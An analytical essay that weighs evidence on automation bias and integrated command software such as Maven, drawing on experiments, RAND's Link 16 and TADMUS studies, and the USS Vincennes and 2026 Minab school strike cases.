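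Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on how often trainees chose correctly. But in one set of clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle.

The trainees had good reason to discount the labels, because the researchers had told them the labels might be wrong. They could also see the stranger for themselves. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar tool, especially when lives are at stake. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, so it does not show that the labels had no effect.

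Participants also had little need for the labels, because they had only one stranger to watch and no crowded scene to search, unlike in the target-search experiment by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull. A gunner might ignore the word "rifle" beside a man who is plainly holding a phone, but still fail to notice a second man because the software has drawn no box around him.

### Showing information or recommending an action

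Software can report what is happening and leave the choice to the officer, or it can recommend what to do. At the river, a status display might show eleven tanks four kilometres from the northern bridge and the reserve battalion's distance from each bridge, while a recommendation might be to send the reserve north.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared these two kinds of help in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Participants decided how to engage enemy targets. One version of the software organised the relevant information, and three others offered different forms of advice on the decision. The researchers varied how often the software was wrong.

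When the software was right, it helped people decide faster than they could without it. The more reliable software's mistakes harmed people's decisions more when it gave advice than when it only organised information. The less reliable software's mistakes harmed decisions in both cases.

A likely reason is that someone who has only the information still has to compare the distances and choose, and may notice in doing so that something is wrong. Someone given a recommendation can skip that work, and has more reason to when the software is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera with a similar pattern, in which people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

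More accurate software can lead to fewer bad decisions even when its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 50 wrong, and its trusting users catch only 10 of those errors. That leaves 40 bad decisions. A worse system gets 200 of 1,000 wrong, and its wary users catch 120, which leaves 80. The first system could still do more harm if its 40 uncaught errors were more serious, for example because they occurred in unusual situations where nobody had tested the software.

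The simulation suggests that designers who can't guarantee good advice should let people inspect the underlying data. A ranked list makes this harder, because it looks like information but also serves as advice on what to read first. If the first six entries on the brigade's screen all concern the north, the commander may make the same decision as if the screen had recommended a bridge. The experiment didn't test a ranked list, so it can't show whether people would treat the ranking as fact or as advice.

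### Missing alerts

When a filter hides an important report, the officer has no advice to accept or reject. The closest evidence comes from warning systems. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) describes an experiment in which air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft sooner and more accurately with reliable software than without it. Their performance fell significantly when the software was imperfect.

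Controllers tended to do worse with software prone to misses than with software prone to false alarms, though Rovira and Parasuraman call the trend marginal. This makes sense because a false alarm, unlike a miss, shows the controller where to look.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to software that worked correctly, then studied what happened the first time it failed, comparing wrong advice with missing advice. This design would suit command software. To test the opacity claim, researchers could give a staff several days of accurate alerts, then hide a report of bridging vehicles in the south.

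## The case that integration reduces confusion

A headquarters can lose a report of bridging vehicles even when it uses no ranking software. If a patrol radios the sighting to the supply section, which keeps its own log, the intelligence officer may never hear about it. The argument for an integrated picture starts with such losses. A brigade that gives up its separate systems may also lose a variety of views, but much of that variety consists of old maps, typing mistakes and logs that nobody else reads.

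### What separate systems cost

Separate systems make soldiers retype data. According to CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), much of the data that decision-support software needs exists only in individual units, often in slides or spreadsheets the units designed themselves. Suppose soldiers receive 200 position reports in an hour and copy each one into two other systems, at 30 seconds a copy. That is 200 minutes of typing for every hour of battle, enough to occupy more than three people. If one copy in a hundred contains a mistake, about four of the 200 reports will be wrong in at least one system, and one wrong digit in a grid reference can misplace a tank company on the map by ten kilometres. If every screen displays the same record, soldiers only have to enter each position once.

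Separate maps can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. If the intelligence section updates its map at 10:00 and the operations section updates its map at 10:20, tanks moving at 20 kilometres an hour will have covered nearly seven kilometres between the two updates. The commander may mistake one tank company for two. A shared map gives every section the latest position and can show the time of the update beside the symbol.

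The cracked pier is a case of two reports that never meet. The engineers have the patrol's remark in a repair log, and the operations section has a plan to send tanks over the same bridge. Software that files both under "northern bridge" could show the crack to anyone who plans a route across it. (A disconnected record also features in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, in Iran.)

Switching between screens uses up attention. An officer who checks five screens in turn, with 20 seconds on each and five seconds to find the right place, leaves each screen unwatched for 105 seconds at a time. The officer also has to remember details from one screen while reading the next. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that experienced US Navy officers doing this in simulated missions confused track 7003 with track 7033,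 remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. A display that keeps an aircraft's number, height and history together gives officers less to remember.

These problems also weaken the objection that separate systems let officers catch each other's errors. Officers can do this only if someone looks at both systems, notices that they differ and has time to find out why. In a hurried headquarters, the officer with the correct map may be in a different tent from the officer who needs it.

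### What officials and users report

Most public evidence about Maven concerns how widely or how fast the military uses it. One example is Cameron Stanley's statement, reported by Croxton, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. ExecutiveGov repeats the figure without naming the systems and says that Maven's users can work "without switching systems". The names matter because if the ten systems served ten different offices, no officer had to switch between them.

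Military use of Maven is growing. NATO acquired its own version in 2025, and a new licence gave every US Marine Corps command access on 1 October 2026. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. The Marines also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so they evidently expect it to save paperwork. Nobody has published a count of wrong or contradictory reports before and after the change.

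Speed is also a poor measure of confusion. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. A headquarters could reach that pace because its officers agree on where everything is, or because they have stopped checking whether they agree.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The most widely repeated figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) writes in the CSET study *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, widely considered the most efficient in US history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the earlier one had more than 2,000 staff.

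Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of targets correctly identified. She studied how the military managed to build the system, and she considers the details of its use unsuitable for publication. She and her team interviewed people who had used, overseen or built the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They did not run a trial in which two cells worked through the same targets.

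The two headcounts may also cover different work. Twenty is the size of a cell, whereas the 2,000 may include people who supported the earlier cell from elsewhere. The twenty also excludes employees of the companies, at least 21 of them, that helped to develop Maven. The 2003 cell faced a real enemy, while the corps practised on simulated and live-fire targets. Satellites and networks also improved over the next twenty years, so a new cell would probably have needed fewer people even with separate software.

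Even so, the gap is so large that part of it is probably real. If the corps's cell actually relied on 200 people instead of 20, the saving would still be tenfold. Probasco plausibly explains the saving by noting that, without Maven, army staffs coordinating artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data, and they collected data, asked for permission and matched weapons to targets by hand. The comparison is moderate evidence that integration saves labour, but almost no evidence about its effect on errors.

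Army leaders hope the system will eventually let units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. At that rate, twenty people working separately would have 72 seconds for each decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* correctly presents the rate as a goal, since no unit has publicly shown that it can reach it.

The comparison has changed as others have repeated it. CSET's later report says that a 20-person team accomplished what had "required" a team of 2,000. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco's study for the claim that the corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Probasco compared numbers of people and gave no figures for time saved or accuracy.

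### Fighter pilots with a shared display

The best numbers on shared pictures come from air combat training. In the mid-1990s, the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties to compare F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that displays aircraft detected by others on each pilot's screen. RAND, a US research organisation, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005).

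Two to eight F-15s flew in each engagement, against up to 16 opponents who had only voice radio. An AWACS radar plane guided the F-15s every time. The table gives the number of enemy aircraft "destroyed" for each F-15 lost.

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Pilots with Link 16 destroyed about 2.6 times as many aircraft for each one they lost as pilots without it, by day and by night. In the daytime, pilots without it lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 they destroyed, and those with it lost about 12.

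RAND's explanation begins with how slowly people report positions by voice. A channel carries about three updates every ten seconds, so one round of updates for the nine aircraft in RAND's example, including the AWACS, would take half a minute on a single channel. A fighter flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in that time. A Link 16 network has 128 time slots a second, each of which can carry one aircraft's position.

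Pilots with only voice radio had to work out an aircraft's position and speed from each spoken report, predict where it would be next, and keep listening for the next report. Pilots with Link 16 told RAND they spent less time on this and more on deciding what to do. They could choose efficient attack routes, approach from a better position and set ambushes. A flight leader could also send the second pilot to attack instead of holding them back to guard against aircraft nobody had located.

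This is strong evidence that a shared display can improve results, because the fighters were otherwise the same and the difference was large. The evidence for RAND's explanation is weaker. It comes from formal interviews with two pilots, one of them a key participant in the trial, and discussions with four more. Nobody recorded what pilots noticed or how they made decisions during the engagements.

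RAND also scored the quality of each pilot's information, but its scoring rule favoured the data link. A position less than a second old earned full marks, one between one and ten seconds old earned a quarter, and an older one earned nothing. A spoken update takes about three seconds, so voice reports could hardly earn full marks. The study's sponsor, the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, also had an interest in the explanation, because it had helped to develop the theory that RAND applied. John Garstka, who monitored the project for that office, had co-written an early version of the theory. This concern applies less to the kill ratios, because the Air Force had already collected them.

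The result is harder to apply to a brigade commander. Link 16 gave pilots more positions and left them to choose targets, so the trial supports sharing information but offers little evidence about ranking or hiding it. A kill ratio also leaves out attacks on civilian aircraft, which a fast shared display could make more likely even while improving the ratio. RAND chose air combat partly because the engagements were simple, and recommended further studies of more complicated missions.

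RAND's studies of the Stryker brigade, a US Army unit with digital networks throughout, are more directly relevant to land command. In a May 2003 exercise, a Stryker brigade had better information and fought more effectively than a light infantry brigade without digital systems, according to Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says*. But the Stryker brigade also had armoured vehicles that light infantry lack, so the network cannot account for all of the difference.

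A later study, RAND (2007), compared two Stryker brigades with the 101st Airborne Division, which had few digital links. All three served in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. The comparison has the advantage of drawing on real operations, but the units served at different times and the insurgency changed between deployments, which makes it harder to attribute differences between the units to their digital links.

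### Navy crews with an extra screen

The TADMUS trial is the closest of these studies to a controlled test of command software. The US Navy began the TADMUS programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Morrison and colleagues put eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, in a simulation of a ship's combat centre. The teams faced crowded coastal airspace where many aircraft had unclear intentions. Each team completed two scenarios with its usual displays and two with a new decision-support screen added, for 32 runs in all.

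At set times, the researchers asked each team which aircraft and ships mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new screen named significantly more of the critical ones early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no clear difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the new screen were also significantly more likely to take the required defensive action in time. They issued about as many warnings as teams without it, so they took more defensive action without being more provocative.

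The researchers also measured something close to confusion. They sorted the teams' voice messages by purpose and found that about 20% served to clear up an uncertainty, such as which aircraft somebody meant. Teams needed significantly fewer of these messages with the new screen. In particular, they asked fewer questions about an aircraft's speed, height, identity or electronic signals, all of which the screen showed.

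However, the new screen was an additional system with no link to the teams' map. Questions about where an aircraft was on the map were just as common with the screen as without it. Morrison and colleagues had predicted this because the displays were not linked, and the officers asked for the two to work together. This suggests that integration would have reduced confusion further, though the trial did not test it.

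The screen's designers also chose not to filter the data or process it heavily. The screen listed aircraft by priority, but mostly it arranged existing data around the decisions officers had to make. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for well-organised displays than for software that chooses what a commander sees.

The study had only eight teams, and the published statistics appear to treat the runs as 16 independent pairs, although each team supplied two of them. That makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are. The screen's developers also helped test it. Still, the participants were experts doing their own job, and every team worked both with and without the screen. No public study of Maven has a comparable design.

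### How one picture can hide a disagreement

A shared picture can reduce arguments by resolving disagreements or by hiding them. Suppose a drone's recognition model gives a 90% chance that a group of vehicles at the river are tanks, while a patrol's description suggests only a 20% chance. Software that averages the two will show 55%, the same figure it would show if both sources suggested 55%.

The shared map shows the same pale tank symbol whether both sources are unsure or they contradict each other, but the commander should respond differently in each case. If both are unsure, a closer look by either might help. If they contradict each other, one of them is badly wrong, and somebody should ask the patrol what it saw.

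An integrated program can compare two conflicting reports and mark the symbol "sources disagree" instead of averaging them. With separate systems, people notice the conflict only if someone happens to see both reports. The Navy's screen included a panel that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, the assumptions behind it, and what was unknown. Officers thought the panel helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They used the quicker displays more often, so a commander in a rush might need the warning on the symbol itself.

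### When a copy looks like confirmation

Combining reports can also create false agreement. Suppose the brigade's staff think there is a 20% chance that an enemy bridging unit is hiding in the southern woods. A patrol then reports seeing one. Such a report is four times as likely when the unit is there as when it isn't.

In 100 situations like this one, the unit would be there in 20, and patrols would report it in 16 of those. In the other 80, patrols would mistake something else for it 16 times. Half of the 32 reports would be correct, so a report raises the chance that the unit is there from 20% to 50%.

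A second patrol, equally reliable and working independently, then reports the same thing. It would do so in about 13 of the 16 cases where the first report is correct and about three of the 16 where it is mistaken, so the chance that the report is correct rises to 80%. But if the second report only copies the first, it will appear in all 32 cases, and the chance should stay at 50%.

Each independent report multiplies the odds by four, and a copy leaves them unchanged.

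| Reports received | Chance if all are independent | Chance if the later ones are copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 50% |
| Three | 94% | 50% |

A commander might plan to move the reserve south only if the chance is above 70%. If the software counted one sighting and a copy of it as two sightings, the commander would move the reserve after a single sighting. This double counting could easily happen, because an allied headquarters might include the patrol's report in its own intelligence summary, which then reaches the brigade through a different feed with a new date and reference number.

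The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 has spread in much the same way. Army Times, CSET's later report and the work of Kahn and colleagues all rely on Probasco for it, so they add almost nothing to her original evidence.

Separate systems do not prevent officers from mistaking a repeated report for confirmation. An officer can hear a rumour by radio, hear it again by telephone, and believe it more the second time. Supporters of integration can fairly reply that a single system is better able to detect the repetition, provided that it records where each report came from.

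1. Each report carries a permanent code for the person or sensor that made the original observation, along with the time of the observation.
2. Anyone who summarises or forwards the report keeps that code attached.
3. The software groups reports that have the same origin and counts each origin once.
4. The display tells the commander how many reports there are and how many separate sources, for example "three reports, one source".

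An ally who wants to protect an informant could pass on the code without the name. The method fails if somebody retypes the report and leaves out the code. Software could then look for similar wording, places and times, but it might mistake two independent sightings for copies. If it did, the chance would stay at 50% when it should be 80%, and the commander would leave the reserve where it was.

Reports can also have different origins without being fully independent. A second patrol that has heard the first one on the radio may go to the woods expecting to see bridging vehicles. If its report is only 1.5 times as likely when the unit is there as when it isn't, the report raises the chance that the unit is there from 50% to 60%. A code identifying each report's source would not show that the first patrol had influenced the second. The same problem arises when a wooden decoy fools both a drone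 and a satellite, or when the same recognition model analyses the images from both.

### One model in many headquarters

A shared model can make the same mistake everywhere at once, a danger that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose five headquarters are looking for a new kind of enemy vehicle, and each one's software has a 10% chance of failing to recognise it. With five models that fail independently, all five headquarters will miss the vehicle once in 100,000 cases, but with one shared model that gives them all the same result, they will all miss it once in ten.

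Each headquarters misses the vehicle equally often whether or not it shares a model with its neighbours. Sharing a model removes the chance that one headquarters notices the vehicle and warns the others, but that loss matters only if neighbours talk to each other and take such warnings seriously.

Using a different model at each headquarters also makes false alarms more likely. If each model has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, five independent models give a 41% chance that at least one headquarters raises it, compared with 10% for a shared model. Staff would have to investigate those alarms, and after enough of them might start ignoring warnings from neighbouring headquarters. In practice, the five models would not be fully independent, because their developers often train them on similar pictures.

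Sharing one model also makes repairs easier to distribute. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and that the developers had quickly improved it. If every headquarters uses the same model, such a repair can reach them all at once. But someone has to notice the fault first, which is harder if every screen shows the same wrong answer.

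Headquarters can share reports without using the same model or even the same system. In an article by AFCEA, a military communications association, Garstka said that US forces had used seven systems to track friendly units, and that not all of these systems worked together. Gateways, which translate data between systems, connected them well enough to improve operations. Garstka was a leading advocate of networked forces, so his view that the benefits don't depend on having one system deserves some weight.

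The river brigade could do the same by sharing its patrol reports and drone images with neighbouring brigades, one of which would analyse the images with a different model. The brigades would pay for a second model and spend time on cases where the two disagreed. They could limit that time by comparing the models only on reports that might change a major decision, such as which bridge to defend.

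## Two failures: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Minab school in 2026

A second source of information can correct the first only if someone compares them. In July 1988, the computers on the USS Vincennes recorded that an aircraft was climbing, while a sailor on the ship reported that it was descending. The captain heard the sailor's report and shot down the aircraft, an airliner with 290 people on board. In February 2026, US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, that a military database still listed as part of a naval base. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but in a different system.

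### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

The USS Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks many aircraft and ships at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from the nearby airport at Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team combined the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony to produce this sequence, given here in Iranian time and nautical miles:

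- 10:13. The Vincennes and a frigate open fire on the gunboats.
- 10:17. Flight 655 takes off, 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar picks it up 47 miles away.
- 10:20. The sailor who supervises identification reports a military signal and a "possible F-14", a fighter that Iran flew. One of the ship's guns jams.
- 10:21. The crew tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Captain Will Rogers raises a hand to show he has heard.
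- 10:22. The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Rogers holds fire, because the ship has detected no fighter radar.
- 10:23. Rogers hears reports that the aircraft is losing altitude and decides to fire.
- 10:24. The ship launches two missiles, which hit the aircraft about eight miles away.

Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. To keep a working gun pointed at them, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

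Nobody on the airliner answered the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and two air traffic centres to monitor the distress frequency. He also criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they meant. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them might have assumed they were for someone else.

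### Altitude, signals and track numbers

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, which could show each aircraft's position, course, speed and identity but not its current altitude. To see the altitude, an officer had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small text display at his own console. Rogers did not usually consult his own display, because he thought his operators were better trained to read theirs.

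The text display showed the aircraft's current altitude. The inquiry's list of what the display showed does not include whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an officer had to read the altitude twice and compare the numbers.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the large screens could show | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, 12,950 feet at missile launch | Nothing current | Falling, later given as 7,800 feet |
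| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Speed | 445 knots |
| Identity | No aircraft type, only a signal that civilian and military aircraft both use | The crew's label, "F-14" | F-14 |
| Route | Inside its air corridor | Position, with the corridor as a single line | Off the path that airliners usually took |

The "F-14" label was the crew's own conclusion. An operator attached it to the aircraft on the large screens at about 10:20, after the identification supervisor's report. Officers who looked up after that saw the aircraft labeled as a fighter. The label could hold at most 24 characters, which left little room to explain that the identification depended on one brief signal.

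The screen showed the air corridor as a line, which may also have misled the crew. The corridor was 20 miles wide, and Flight 655 was about 3.4 miles from the centre. Rogers thought this suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept to the centre line. If the screen had shown the corridor's full width, the aircraft would have appeared well inside it.

The label was based on a signal from a system called identification friend or foe. A ship sends a radio query, and a device on the aircraft replies with a numbered code in one of several modes. Mode II is for military aircraft, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight. The ship's main computer matched replies to the aircraft it was tracking and recorded no Mode II reply from Flight 655.

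The identification supervisor also had a separate indicator, which received replies from a fixed area until someone moved it. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the indicator was still receiving replies from around the airport, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched the airliner with a Mode II code, 1100, that could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

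Another sailor, the tactical information coordinator, then queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III. The check was sensible and the result correct, but it did not change his mind. A fighter can also reply in Mode III, so the result neither confirmed nor ruled out an F-14.

Track numbers may also have caused confusion. The system first reported the airliner to other ships as 4474, then changed its number to 4131. At 10:22, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got data on a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots.

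Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the data link. Someone could still have called up the old number and read the wrong aircraft's details. The ship's written report later that day gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, which is much closer to the other aircraft's speed than to the airliner's actual speed. This could be a coincidence, and the report's altitude of 7,800 feet does not match the other aircraft's altitude of 11,900 feet. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the wreckage, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

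### How the crew came to believe in a fighter

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. The crew also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake the year before.

A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist suggested that the tactical information coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. They reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had ended, so this was an expert opinion about one man under stress, with no test to support it.

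Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out only distances, which listeners took for altitudes, or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his display. Distances of 11, then 10, then nine miles could easily be mistaken for a descent from 11,000 feet to 9,000.

Three other people on watch supported the coordinator's report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they might not have reached their conclusions independently. They could hear one another on shared voice circuits, so all four reports may have had one source.

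The senior air-defence officer beside Rogers passed on the reports without checking the altitude on his own console. He testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that a quick look would have shown the officer that the aircraft was climbing.

Two crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, recalled correctly judging from the aircraft's signal that it was an Iranian "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular airliner. They remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft harmless to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere.

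This comparison shows that people could interpret the available signals correctly at the time. It doesn't show that the Sides had better displays, since its crew was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

### Poor displays or unread data

Crowe's review supports the view that the displays were poor. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, he wrote that a captain should have some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted vital data on the large screens, so that officers would not have to shift their attention between displays. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on those screens, and asked the Navy to find a way to make the identification indicator follow the selected aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays.

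The opposing view is that the machines worked and the crew failed to use them. Time reported in 1988 that leaked findings blamed the men who operated the equipment. Fogarty wrote that Aegis performed as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew did not overrule it. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe writes that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system correctly recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code. These were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same mode and flew along civilian routes.

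The senior air-defence officer apparently never looked at the altitude figure he was contradicting. It is therefore also too strong to say that the crew "rejected" it, and this was not a clear case of algorithm aversion.

Both views can be partly right. The correct altitude was available on the consoles, but officers had to look away from the main picture to find it, and look again to see whether it was rising or falling. This design makes mistakes more likely in a gun battle, even if a trained officer should still have checked. The inquiry could not establish which factor mattered more, because investigators could not recover the records showing what Rogers and his two closest advisers had selected on their consoles at the critical moment.

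The two senior reviewers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still dive and attack. If Crowe was right, Rogers might have fired even with the correct altitude on the large screen. He would still have faced an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield, flying towards him and ignoring his warnings.

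Crew assignments may have mattered as much as the screen layout. A 1992 thesis listed in the Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, explains the case by organisational and contextual factors instead of stress alone. Some evidence in the inquiry supports this view. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to report to headquarters by radio. The officer's replacement at his old console had not finished qualifying for the post. Crist believed that this change removed a second check on the information that reached the captain.

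The crew's errors also reached headquarters, which had no usable live data link to check the ship's account. Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the ship's tapes, which later proved this wrong, investigators would have had several witnesses who agreed on a descent that never happened.

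### A school on a former base

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once belonged to the base. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others were from local families, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The fullest account of the strike is an investigation by Bloomberg, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. With other reports, it gives this sequence:

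- Between 2013 and 2016, somebody fenced the school off from the base, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, takes these details from the New York Times. Bloomberg's satellite images suggest the work was complete by 2017.
- As early as 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database.
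- In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack on Iran, which left planners less time to finalise targets.
- On 28 February, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds.
- In March, the Pentagon began its full inquiry.

Sources differ on the death toll at the Minab school. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

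Physical evidence suggests that the missile was American. The Intercept (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat identified it as a Tomahawk, which no other party to the war was using. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

### What the records said and what reviewers believed

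The main database conflicted with satellite images and public sources about the site. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still marked the school building as part of the military installation. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, play markings and a football pitch. The school had been online for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

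Planners entered the site into Maven Smart System with its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The published accounts don't describe what reviewers then saw. The screen may have shown the date of the classification or a recent image, or only the label. Nobody outside the inquiry can therefore tell whether reviewers overlooked the problem or the display didn't show it.

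A proposed target normally passes through several stages of review, which may involve intelligence analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Extra reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same record, as with headquarters that share one recognition model.

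The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's artificial intelligence and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. If the account is right, these staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That would be an omission error, and a reviewer would struggle to notice it because a screen without a warning looks the same whether or not the software has checked the record.

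The case supports the argument for integrated systems, because a correct observation was stored where targeting staff were unlikely to see it. If both systems had filed their records under the same coordinates, the analyst's remarks could have appeared beside the target. But connecting the databases might not have been enough, because software could still have scored an old remark below the threshold, or displayed the military label without mentioning the remark that contradicted it.

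Minab also supports the warning about trusting an integrated picture. Users who see many feeds on one screen may assume that a person or the software has already compared them, while an officer who opens five separate systems at least knows that the comparison still has to be done.

### The schedule and the missing reviewers

People involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that staff in earlier conflicts had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets on its first day, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. These times cover preparing the lists, including assessing how well targets matched the operation's aims, so they do not mean that each target received only minutes of review.

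The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

If a basic check for civilians took one hour per target, a team of ten working 12-hour days could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight days, while one person would need 83 days. The full team might not have finished in the final days before the attack, but it could have started earlier or concentrated on sites near civilian buildings.

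Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have exposed the error. The team's work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, so a reviewer would at least have had a reason to ask about a building with a playground.

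The shortage of time explains only part of the failure. The school had been visibly separate from the base for about a decade, and analysts had no war to prepare for during most of that period. The record was already wrong, and the deadline made a late correction less likely.

### Whether Maven was at fault

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to expect something different from such tools than what the contracts specify.

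Palantir's defence is consistent with what the officials said. The company may have met its contractual obligations, but the headquarters still lacked a check that some of its staff believed the software performed.

After the strike, Palantir added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looking for reasons to disqualify it and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many. No public test shows how many errors it misses. Because the tool gives staff more reason to expect a warning, they may be even less inclined to check a target it has not flagged.

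In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that his sources, including former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain long lists of possible targets. He argues that artificial intelligence would probably not have made this error, because it could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet.

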